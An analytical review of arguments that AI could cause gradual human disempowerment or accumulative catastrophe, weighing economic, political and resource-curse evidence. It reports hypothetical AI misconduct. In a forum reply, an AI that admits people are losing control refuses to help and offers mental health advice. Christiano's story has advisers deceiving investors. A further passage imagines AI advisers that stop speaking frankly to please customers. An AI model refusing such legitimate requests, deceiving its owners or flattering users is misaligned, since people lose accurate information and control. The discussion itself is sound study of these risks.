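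There may not be a single threshold. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) points out that resilience is always resilience to a particular threat. A country with plenty of spare generators could cope well with a blackout but badly with a flood of forged government messages. Regulators also have to decide how much risk justifies caution. Vredenburgh argues that this level is probably vague, so one more AI system never seems to push the risk past it, even when a regulator knows the risk is close to that level.

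Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, and replies that its complexity is an advantage because the world is just as interconnected. That interconnectedness is a good reason to distrust simpler models, but it does not make hers usable. Her suggestion to build simulations and monitoring systems is more practical. Vredenburgh points to a precedent in the stress tests that central banks use to estimate how a sudden shock would affect a bank. These tests use known quantities such as capital and liquidity, and anyone designing one for public trust would first have to find something comparable to measure.

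The harms may also fail to combine. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that some interactions between failures reinforce the disruption while others help institutions absorb or contain it. In the worked example, every harm lowers *R* and nothing raises it. If AI tools also added 2 points to weekly repairs, the country would recover from the 30% shock in about eleven weeks, even with all five harms. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that worsens the danger and leave out organised resistance. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes an overall trend towards fragility, and that assumption needs evidence.

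Whether harms happen together matters more than how many there are. Suppose a power failure and a payments failure each have a one in ten chance of happening in any year. If they are independent, both happen in 1% of years. If the same fault in a shared AI model causes both, both happen in 10% of years. The average number of failures is the same either way, so a regulator who adds up expected losses sector by sector could miss the difference. This supports Kasirzadeh's call to look across sectors, but the extra danger in this example comes from a shared fault, not gradual weakening.

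The largest gap in the argument is between collapse and permanent collapse. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) counts a worldwide collapse as existential only if it is "truly unrecoverable", and explicitly excludes new dark ages, however terrible. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but not that the world cannot recover, and most of the disruption did pass. The MISTER scenario itself ends with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse only a possibility.

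A catastrophe can count as existential even if recovery is possible. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagines a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown, and argues that it should still count as an existential catastrophe. So Kasirzadeh needs to show only that recovery would be very unlikely. Even that requires some account of why survivors scattered across the world could not rebuild over several centuries, perhaps with institutions quite unlike today's, but MISTER covers only the first months or years. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, about catastrophic rather than existential risk, and her argument supports that version much better.

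### Present harms and existential risk

Researchers who study the present harms of AI, such as discrimination and surveillance, have often been at odds with those who study existential risk. Kasirzadeh cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, this division is a mistake, because some of the present harms are early stages of an existential catastrophe.

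Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor AI's effects in each sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators track risks across the banking system. Under her proposal, a central authority would oversee the most advanced AI development. Both groups of researchers could support this, and some on the present-harms side already accept part of the reasoning. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, but also argues that work on pressing, tangible problems can reduce existential risk even if no one prioritizes that risk.

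Agreement on some policies leaves the underlying dispute unresolved. Kasirzadeh herself attributes the split partly to differences in values, including how much weight people give to the distant future, which a theory about causes cannot settle. She also says that not every social harm has existential implications. An AI hiring tool that unfairly rejects disabled applicants does serious harm even if it doesn't affect the odds of collapse, so people who study such tools have reason to worry about a framework that ranks harms by their contribution to a catastrophe.

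The hypothesis is also of little help in setting priorities. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one and wants safety researchers to give both equal attention, but she does not estimate the probability of either. A regulator with ten inspectors would still have to decide how many to send to the laboratories building the most capable systems and how many to the banks, hospitals and power companies already using AI.

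## The argument that institutions serve people because they need them

A society could avoid the collapse Kasirzadeh describes and still stop serving its people. In the gradual disempowerment scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, this happens because institutions no longer need people's work, taxes and cooperation.

### The six claims

The argument consists of five premises and a conclusion:

1. The economy, the state and other large institutions broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
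2. Institutions do this for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and institutions rely on human labour and thought.
3. If institutions came to rely less on people, both kinds of influence would weaken, and institutions might drift away from what people want.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
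5. Institutions affect one another, so one that has drifted can make the others drift too.
6. Conclusion: if several institutions drifted together, people would probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and might be unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Implicit alignment is the part of an institution's alignment with the public that comes from its need for people. Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an institution without it.

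The argument is hard to test because no large economy or state has ever run without human labour, so all the evidence is indirect. If institutions serve people mainly because of law, habit or kindness, replacing workers with AI might do much less harm than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Workers who are also customers

Kulveit and colleagues describe the modern economy as mostly people making things for other people. They report that pay for labour in the United States has stayed at around 60% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) for over a century. Consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the buyers have money to spend, mostly from their own work.

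People also steer the economy deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and ethical shopping, but most of their influence comes from ordinary purchases. If AI systems did the work, people would have less to spend, and companies might do better by selling to whoever owned the AI systems, or to other automated companies. Strikes would also stop being effective, because employers could replace the strikers with AI systems.

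This need not look like a decline at first. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that making one product takes ten one-hour tasks, and that there are 100 hours of workers' time and 400 hours of machine time. Machines work as fast as people but can do only the automated tasks. Competition sets hourly pay at the amount one more hour of a worker's time would add to output.

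| Tasks automated | Products made | Pay per hour, in products |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 5 of 10 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 7 of 10 | 33 | 0.33 |
| 9 of 10 | 50 | 0.10 |

Automation raises pay at first because it lets workers concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do. Machine time is plentiful, so human work limits production. An economist looking at the figures when machines can do seven tasks would see that pay had more than tripled. But once machines can do nine tasks, the last one needs only 50 hours of human work, and workers have to compete with machines for the other 50 hours. Pay falls back to where it started, although the economy produces five times as much, and workers now receive a fifth of that output.

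The collapse depends on how fast the number of machines grows and on whether they can eventually do every task. With 1,000 hours of machine time, the last human task would limit production again, and pay would jump to one product an hour. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays with a closely related argument, Drago and Laine (2025) mention a version of Korinek and Suh's model in which machines can never do some tasks. Wages fall sharply in that version too, but later recover.

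Drago and Laine expect companies to replace their staff with AI from the bottom up, a process they call pyramid replacement. A company would first stop hiring junior employees, then lay off the ones it has during a recession or after a bad quarter, and finally replace its managers, because they slow the AI systems down. Drago and Laine acknowledge that regulation, unions and sceptical investors could slow this process, and that jobs which depend on prestige or personal contact may last longer.

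### Ideas and the people who hold them

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture, by which they mean beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They treat ideas as competing to spread. Until now an idea could survive only if people held it and passed it on. This tended to favour useful ideas, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, because the communities that adopted them did well. It also limited the damage bad ideas could do, since a belief that ruined its community would eventually lose its believers.

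AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, so in principle an idea could spread because AI systems reproduce it easily, regardless of its effect on people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney is a weak example of an idea spreading without people, because it was mostly spread by people who found it interesting.

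The old limit on harmful ideas was also never very strong. Beliefs that justified slavery lasted for centuries, because a community can prosper while many of its members suffer. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection was imperfect but claim that it at least ruled out the worst cases. Even so, people probably have less implicit alignment to lose in culture than in the economy. And as long as people are paying customers, a company whose AI systems produce things nobody wants to watch or read will lose money. The danger to culture therefore depends partly on people losing their spending power first.

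### Taxes, soldiers and officials

A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy, because productive citizens pay more. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued that relying on citizens for labour, taxes and military service helped make states more responsive to them. If most tax revenue came from the profits of AI companies, a government could neglect its schools without becoming poorer.

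A government also needs soldiers and police officers. If it antagonises them too much, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the security services. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken these limits, and might allow a government to stop a protest before it started.

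Ordinary officials also have discretion over how to apply the law in each case. A benefits officer might accept a form that arrived a day late because the applicant had been in hospital. The same discretion allows officials to take bribes or favour their friends, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that an automated administration might be more efficient and less corrupt. With automation, people would get better everyday service but lose the protection that officials' discretion gives them against bad orders.

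Voters in a democracy can dismiss a government that neglects them, partly because a leader who loses an election and refuses to leave needs soldiers, judges and officials to cooperate. The control voters have through elections therefore depends in part on the state's need for human staff.

### Losing influence and losing a livelihood

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but may still live well. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

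| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer but control a shrinking share of wealth and decisions | People cannot afford enough food, land or energy |
| Culture | Human art thrives, but AI systems produce most of what people see and read | People cannot follow the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but votes change little | The government ignores or represses its citizens, under laws they cannot understand |

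Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. These peoples' artists have better tools and reach wider audiences than before, and contacts between tribes are stronger, but their cultures remain marginal in their countries.

Relative disempowerment could turn into absolute disempowerment if people had to compete with automated companies for resources in fixed supply. Suppose a family's income rises from 100 to 300 while the cost of the land, energy and food it needs rises from 30 to 360. The family could no longer afford to live, even if it had unlimited AI-made entertainment. People are at a disadvantage in this competition because an AI system can work for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

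This requires more assumptions than relative disempowerment does. Automated companies would have to compete with people for the same resources and outbid them, without any government stepping in with rationing or subsidies. In the ten-task example, people's share of income shrinks, but their pay ends up no lower than it began.

### Evidence from oil states

A rentier state lives largely on income from outside, such as oil revenue, so it has less need to tax its people. Kulveit and colleagues use these states to illustrate what happens when a government depends less on its citizens, as do Drago and Laine. Drago and Laine's term "intelligence curse" echoes the "resource curse", the idea that natural wealth can leave a country worse off. They expect governments and companies that get their wealth from AI to lose interest in ordinary people, as they think resource-rich states neglect their citizens.

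In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) scored 113 states from 0 to 10 for how democratic they were between 1971 and 1997. He tested whether reliance on oil exports predicted a lower score five years later, after allowing for the earlier score, income, religion and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An increase of one standard deviation in oil reliance went with a drop of 0.49 points. A state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, whose fuel exports were worth about 45% of GDP, would lose 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings governments little direct income.

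To look for the mechanism, Ross also controlled for how much revenue a government raised through personal and corporate taxes, and the estimated effect of oil fell by 17%. So taxation may explain part of the effect, but most of it has to come from something else, such as spending on patronage or on the security forces.

The most prominent challenge came from Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. A country's history might explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy, in which case oil would not be the cause. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only 8 became less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. Ross's earlier study is open to the same challenge, because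 he reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant once he allowed for fixed differences between countries.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s. But no country produced economically significant amounts of oil before 1918, and until the late 1960s a few international companies kept most of the profits from non-Western oil. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate they cite, expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

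After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, which Andersen and Ross defined as countries with at least $100 of oil income per person a year. When they raised the threshold to $500, the difference was fivefold. They also pointed out that comparing each oil state only with its own past hides this gap, because oil states did become slightly more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states changed much more.

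The average effect was modest. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by one point over five years if the effect began in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low, because their model averages autocracies with democracies, where oil may have no effect. They also say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change.

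If they are right about nationalisation, it matters who receives the money from AI. A government that collected large taxes from AI companies could come to resemble an oil state. If a country's people lost their jobs to foreign AI systems, its government would still depend on their taxes but would have less income to tax.

Later work mostly supports a link between oil and autocracy. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies that found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy. He also describes a field experiment in the Indonesian district of Blora, where people monitored public officials more closely after a "taxation" treatment but not after a "windfall" treatment. The experiment is some of the most direct evidence that paying taxes makes people hold a government to account. Cross-country comparisons support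 that mechanism less firmly, which Ross thinks may be due to missing and inaccurate data.

Other researchers think the resource curse applies less widely. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner suggest that it may exist only in particular times or places. The United States and Canada industrialised with the help of resource revenues and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. In *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, Treisman found that even large increases in mineral income have only a minor effect on the political regime in countries with an established oil industry.

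The argument about AI depends most on what oil does to countries that are already democratic, where the evidence is weakest. Ross's review concludes that oil's most reliable effect is to keep autocracies in power. Some studies find that it also makes democracies more stable, while others find no such effect, or harm under certain conditions. There are few oil-rich democracies to study, especially outside the rich world. In the 2001 study, Ross noted that large oil discoveries seem to have done no discernible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. So there is good reason to expect that AI revenue would help autocrats stay in power, but much less reason to expect that it would make a healthy democracy undemocratic.

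The comparison with oil may also understate how little a government with AI would need its citizens. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but oil-rich governments still need soldiers, officials and engineers, all of whom AI could replace. Many of these governments spend heavily on patronage and public services to keep people content, which suggests that they still need their citizens' acquiescence, while a government with automated security forces might not need it.

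### Pensioners, children and rights

States already support many people who do no work, by paying pensions, educating children and caring for people who will never be well enough to have a job. If institutions served people only because they needed them, these groups should fare much worse than they do.

A defender can answer that children will work later, and that pensioners and people with severe illnesses have relatives who work now. A government that stopped paying pensions would anger the pensioners' sons and daughters in the army and the civil service. On this view, the state's need for some people protects the rest until the state needs hardly anyone. The answer is reasonable, but it makes the premise hard to disprove, because almost everyone who receives help is related to someone the state needs.

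How governments treat foreigners is a better test, since a government usually needs neither their taxes nor their votes. Rich countries send aid to poor ones, so need is not the only motive, but they typically give well under 1% of their national income. This suggests that people would still get something from institutions that no longer needed them, but a much smaller share of national income than they get now.

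Slavery is a problem for this argument, because slave-owners depended on the people they enslaved and still treated them terribly. For the argument to work, people must be able to refuse as well as be needed. Kulveit and colleagues come close to saying this when they stress that states rely on widespread voluntary compliance. The argument is more convincing with this condition added, because workers who can leave and soldiers who can disobey have bargaining power, which they would lose if machines could replace them.

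Rights may also rest on law and shared norms more than on anyone's usefulness. A judge who upholds a pensioner's claim does not ask what the pensioner contributes, and Norway's government did not abandon its citizens when it found oil. Such norms can outlast the conditions that produced them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people write, interpret and enforce the laws, and that governments have revoked rights and seized property within a few years. They also cite MacInnes and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that competition forces states to adopt whatever works, "whether or not it is good for people". A country that kept expensive commitments to its citizens might fall behind one that did not.

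The strength of that pressure is uncertain. Today's democracies spend heavily on people who are not economically useful, and many of these democracies are among the richest and most secure countries in the world. But they have never had to compete with a country that could do without its people. Norms could well protect people for a generation or two, but they would protect people permanently only if each new generation kept believing in them, perhaps in a culture that AI systems had largely produced.

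### Owning the machines

Even if nobody needed their work, people might keep their influence by owning the AI systems, living on dividends and directing companies as shareholders. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, calls this a real possibility, and perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human perspective, but does not expect it by default in a competitive AI economy. Kulveit and colleagues recount his comparison to the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

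One difficulty is that people spend part of what they earn, while automated firms with no human shareholders could reinvest everything. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth, which grows by 5% a year after their living costs, and such firms own the other 1%, which grows by 15%. After about fifty years, the firms would own as much as people. People would by then be more than eleven times as rich as at the start, so they would lose relative power without becoming poor. The example assumes that the law lets a firm exist without human owners. Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems may effectively come to own themselves, but a government could forbid this. If people owned every share in the fast-growing firms, the gains would belong to them.

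Owners would still have to control what they owned. A shareholder who cannot understand a company's decisions has to trust somebody's account of them, like the investors in Christiano's story, whose advisers deceive them. A faithful AI adviser would help with this, but it would help less with conflicts between owners. If every country had a perfectly loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to an arms race, or each might advise its own side to keep building weapons because it could not trust the others.

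Ownership is also very unequal. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell sets out the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that the wealth of the rich grows faster than that of the poor, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns, and the bigger the endowment, the higher the return. Trammell notes that concentrated ownership drives income inequality only if what is owned generates a large share of all income. Today someone with no capital can still earn part of the 60% of income that goes to labour. In a fully automated economy that person would earn nothing, so humans could own every company while most people had no influence over any of them.

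A commenter on a copy of Millidge's post on the forum LessWrong disputes the historical comparison, arguing that the aristocracy was never a single class with a common interest. The commenter also argues that a peaceful loss of human control is much less troubling if AI systems deserve to inherit the future, as children do. The first point complicates both sides of the debate, because people are not a single class either, and those who own AI companies might gladly accept changes that leave everyone else without influence.

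### Redistribution and other rescues

A government could deal with unequal ownership by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes the blog No Set Gauge's view that the result would, at best, resemble a much richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone without capital can affect the wider world.

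Supporting everyone might be cheap by then. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that giving everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000 would soon become affordable if the economy doubled every few months. Even a small share of output could be enough, since half a per cent of an economy a thousand times the size of today's would be worth five times everything the world produces now. This is a good reason to think that relative disempowerment need not become absolute. But the essay also warns that people in power would have less incentive to care about everyone else. They might not make such payments even if they could afford them.

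Kulveit and colleagues also object that redistribution, which is meant to make up for people's lost economic power, would move the problem from the economy to the state. The government now needs its citizens' taxes, which gives them some power over it. If citizens instead lived on government payments funded by AI companies, the government would need their taxes less and could threaten to cut off its critics.

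They see the same difficulty with other remedies. A government could protect people from manipulative AI-made media by regulating it, but officials would then gain great power over what citizens read and believe. Giving citizens more direct control over the government would leave it more exposed to whatever was shaping their opinions. The influence institutions have on one another can also do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to influence both government policy and public attitudes, and automated companies could do the same to weaken the rules that limit them.

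The same incentives also operate everywhere at once. AI companies want light regulation, governments want to keep up with rival states, and some people in relationships with AI companions want to reduce the stigma. None of them is trying to disempower humanity, but no unaffected institution may be left to correct the others.

This shows only that a rescue could fail, not that it would. If institutions can help as well as harm one another, a healthy state could repair the economy, as governments did when they banned child labour and broke up monopolies. The premise that AI systems will pursue harmful rewards more effectively has a similar gap, because tax inspectors and regulators can use AI too. The conclusion follows only if institutions drift faster than healthier ones can correct them, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate either speed.

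How much people depend on government payments also varies with how a country arranges them. Ministers have far more leverage over citizens who live on a monthly benefit that the government can cancel than over citizens who own shares in AI companies outright. But shareholders need courts to uphold their ownership and officials to carry out the courts' rulings, so the shares would be only as safe as those institutions.

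## Whether people would notice the change and reverse it

Shares, votes and courts protect people only if somebody uses them in time. All the slow scenarios assume nobody does, or that those who try fail. In Christiano's story, officials could replace a bad measure while they still understand what it leaves out. Governments could break up Critch's production web while people can still feed themselves without it. Before a shock arrives, they could also rebuild the resilience that Kasirzadeh worries about. If people reliably took these chances, a slow AI catastrophe would be an ordinary, though perhaps expensive, policy problem.

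To reverse the change, people have to notice that they are losing influence, want it back, and still have the means to get it back. If each of these had an 80% chance, independently of the others, a society would have about an even chance of changing course. But a slow process allows more than one attempt. With four independent attempts at the same odds, all would fail only about 6% of the time. Optimists about slow catastrophe mostly expect repeated chances like these, while pessimists expect each attempt to be harder than the last.

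### Noticing the loss

People tend to notice a loss of control when it makes them worse off, and in these scenarios most people are better off for a while. A health minister whose department uses good AI systems sees shorter queues and rising poll numbers. Those figures don't show whether the department could still overrule the systems, and a minister who agrees with the systems' decisions has little reason to find out.

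*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control within armed forces might also decline too subtly for anyone to detect before people have ceded their authority. It suggests borrowing methods from forecasting and long-term studies, but somebody would first have to define gradual disempowerment precisely enough to measure it.

Kulveit and colleagues assume that institutions start out serving people fairly well. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum essay, objects that the signals warning people of problems were already weak before AI. Between 2012 and 2015, for example, American policymakers moved away from using test scores to hold schools accountable. Thomas Kane of Harvard attributes a long decline in pupils' progress to the loss of this "early warning system". Researchers still found the decline, though, so the example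 shows only that the signal was weakened.

Some of the change would also be hard to miss, such as people losing their jobs to AI. The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that if the danger is gradual, people can learn as it unfolds and respond much better than they could today, with powerful AI to help them. He would therefore leave most of the work until then and concentrate now on AI takeovers and coups, which may leave no time to respond. This is sensible if people learn faster than they lose the ability to act. But people could notice unemployment without noticing that they were permanently losing control. Voters might demand generous benefits in response to mass unemployment, get them, and consider the problem solved.

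### Wanting the influence back

Some people would notice the change and not object. Jedlička expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology, including staff at AI companies and their suppliers. Others may become personally attached to AI systems. He cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. People who grew up with far more capable AI companions might resent any attempt to restrict those systems.

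Davidson is a sceptic, but he tried to construct the best case for the other side. In his story, about twenty leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete. People who hand more decisions to AI get ahead of their neighbours, and adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some decide that AI systems deserve to inherit the future, and others decide that nothing twenty years away matters much. Customers dislike having these beliefs challenged, so developers gradually stop selling AI systems that speak frankly about the subject. Anyone who wants to can see what is happening, but most people deny it or deny that it is bad.

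Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such large cultural changes unlikely. One reason was that culture often changes because older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch.

People could also make the trade knowingly. In the same discussion, one of Kulveit's co-authors imagined a leader who accepts a century of wealth and power in exchange for giving an AI system full control of the leader's domain afterward. Each person who accepts such a deal puts pressure on others to do the same, because those who refuse may lose their position sooner.

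Starving people would surely want a change, so this part of the argument is much stronger for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment. Davidson makes a similar concession about warnings. He finds it less plausible that AI advisers would fail to warn people that everyone will die than that they would fail to warn them of a future much worse than they could have had.

### Still having the means

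Skills disappear if nobody uses them. Suppose a tax office with 100 experienced inspectors gives its assessments to an AI system and stops recruiting. If a tenth of the inspectors leave each year, about 59 remain after five years, 35 after ten and 12 after twenty. The office could probably go back to human assessment by hiring after five years, but after twenty it would have few people left to train the recruits.

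*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, argues that disempowerment becomes irreversible because each time an institution bypasses people, it weakens their capacity to exercise judgement. In this account, people eventually lack the expertise and standing to contest what the AI systems decide, even though they keep their votes and formal authority.

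But if the AI systems do follow instructions, they would also follow an instruction to hand the work back. The tax office could have its system train new inspectors. The obstacle would be the cost of paying people for years to do slowly what a machine already did well. A company that tried this while its competitors did not might go bankrupt before it finished. So in scenarios without hostile AI, people mostly lose the ability to reverse the change individually. They could still reverse it if enough of them acted together, which may require a government that responds to them.

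Even today, it is unclear how much governments respond to ordinary citizens. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 American policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. That interpretation is open to dispute, but if it is right, citizens' influence on policy is already a weak safeguard, and AI would weaken it further.

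### Organised resistance

Jedlička's objection about one-sided feedback applies to Kulveit and colleagues as well as to Kasirzadeh. Both, he argues, treat people as onlookers, although periods of disruptive technological change have repeatedly produced organised resistance. He gives three cases of it:

- In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, broke the machines that threatened their livelihoods. Parliament made this punishable by death.
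- In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, English farm workers destroyed threshing machines.
- In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it.

All three groups noticed the threat and wanted to stop it. Jedlička says that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was "often short-lived", and textile machinery spread anyway. The writers did better, but the studios still needed them. This history suggests that people would notice and care, but it gives little reason to think they could win once employers can do without them. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. They would probably have to organise before AI could replace them.

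Jedlička argues that people could also react before they lose their jobs. Just as depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, people who believe AI is about to transform society could react strongly enough to redirect that transformation. He calls this a "social singularity" and thinks it could come before any technical breakthrough. A society that acted this early would still have all its bargaining power.

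He also expects countries to take different approaches. The European Union has strong worker protections and stricter AI laws, China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. These differences make a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely. A country that kept human officials would also show other countries what they had given up, and would still have people who knew how to do the work. But this helps only if cautious countries can stay cautious without falling behind, and in Critch's story the stricter ones relax their rules or become irrelevant.

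The charge that these scenarios leave out conflict is partly unfair. David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that many citizens living on a basic income might become something like full-time activists, because lobbying the government would be their only way to get ahead. They would be campaigning for larger payments, though, and not necessarily for control. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolution, and expect automated security forces to prevent it. Jedlička gives no estimate of how often resistance would succeed. He warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not be as lucky with AI, and accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

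### The example of kings

In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit cited the British monarchy as a precedent for losing power while keeping the title. British officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name, through a chain of organisations going back to about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over the taxes and could spend the money, but today's king has almost no say.

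Another commenter objected that monarchs did not lose power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II defied it and was deposed, and French revolutionaries beheaded Louis XVI. British monarchs gave up the rest of their power peacefully only after these examples. On this reading, the precedent looks more like a violent AI takeover of a few countries, followed by surrender elsewhere.

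The objection is right about the history, but it isn't very reassuring. Charles I knew he was losing power, badly wanted to keep it and had an army, and he still lost it. Noticing a loss of power and wanting to stop it are clearly not enough.

The same commenter thought persuasion had also played a part. The French court read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because none of its defenders was as witty. AI might make this less of a problem, since it makes witty writing easy to produce. Even if groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of what AI systems wrote, their material might be about as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer their message.

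### Asking the AI systems

If the AI systems are honest, somebody could ask them where things are heading. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in a comment on the forum post presenting Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He assumes that developers have learned to build capable AI systems that faithfully serve whoever uses them, at little extra cost. Leaders would then ask what would follow from each way of running a government or company, and reject any that would lead to people losing all control. Greenblatt expects selfishness alone to keep at least some people in charge, because shareholders, board members and ministers want to keep their own power.

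Kulveit doubts that leaders have that kind of freedom. In his view, chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and an institution's AI systems would be aligned with the institution. One reply in the thread gives a hypothetical example in which such a system confirms that people are losing control and that only a massive reform of government could help. The system then refuses to assist because destabilising the government is illegal, and offers mental health advice instead.

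Another reply was that asking would be too slow, because a company whose AI systems can simulate a human meeting in seconds could not wait days for a real one. Greenblatt answered that owners who let AI systems run a company can still occasionally ask whether they are about to lose it. This seems right, and it greatly weakens the argument from speed.

What people would do with the answer is a harder problem. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI system that satisfies people's preferences does not make them any wiser. Someone who prefers not to have cherished beliefs questioned will get an adviser that doesn't question those beliefs. Developers could build advisers that push people towards wiser choices, but then people would no longer fully control the advisers.

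A participant in the thread replied, adapting an argument from Christiano, that people who listen to good advice keep their share of influence whatever everyone else does. If only 1% listened, human influence might fall a hundredfold, but it would fall only once. The argument holds for advice about keeping one's property, but not for problems that nearly everyone has to solve together. If half the world's leaders let their AI systems negotiate a treaty against reckless automation and the other half refuse, the race to automate will continue.

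Davidson thinks agreement would be easier than this suggests, because a few countries and companies would dominate AI and would deal with one another repeatedly. But in his own attempt at the opposing case, he argues that to check that a rival's AI system will keep a promise, a country's system would have to inspect all the rival's training data and code. The rival would refuse, for fear that the other country would learn its secrets. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that even when everyone gains from cooperating, there may be no obviously right way to divide the gains.

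Duvenaud compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human representatives, who can see what is coming but earn less than humans who work for themselves. Taxes and land prices rise until even the monkeys who own shares have to sell the forest. The analogy leaves out an advantage people have. As Davidson said of a similar comparison, an AI economy would start out producing goods for people, whereas the human economy does not produce them for monkeys.

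Experiments have not settled whether AI systems that are individually loyal would serve people well collectively. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that individually aligned agents can form a misaligned collective, but acknowledges that none of the studies it discusses on this point shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. People could also lose control by relying on AI advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only talk gains the power to act as its user stops second-guessing it. A test before release might miss this even if it confirmed that no single answer could do much harm, because trust grows over many answers.

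The case for AI advisers is strongest for a few powerful people who want to stay powerful. It is much weaker for someone like a retired bus driver, who may get a perfect explanation of the situation but have nothing to bargain with. Davidson accepts that power could become extremely concentrated, but he guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

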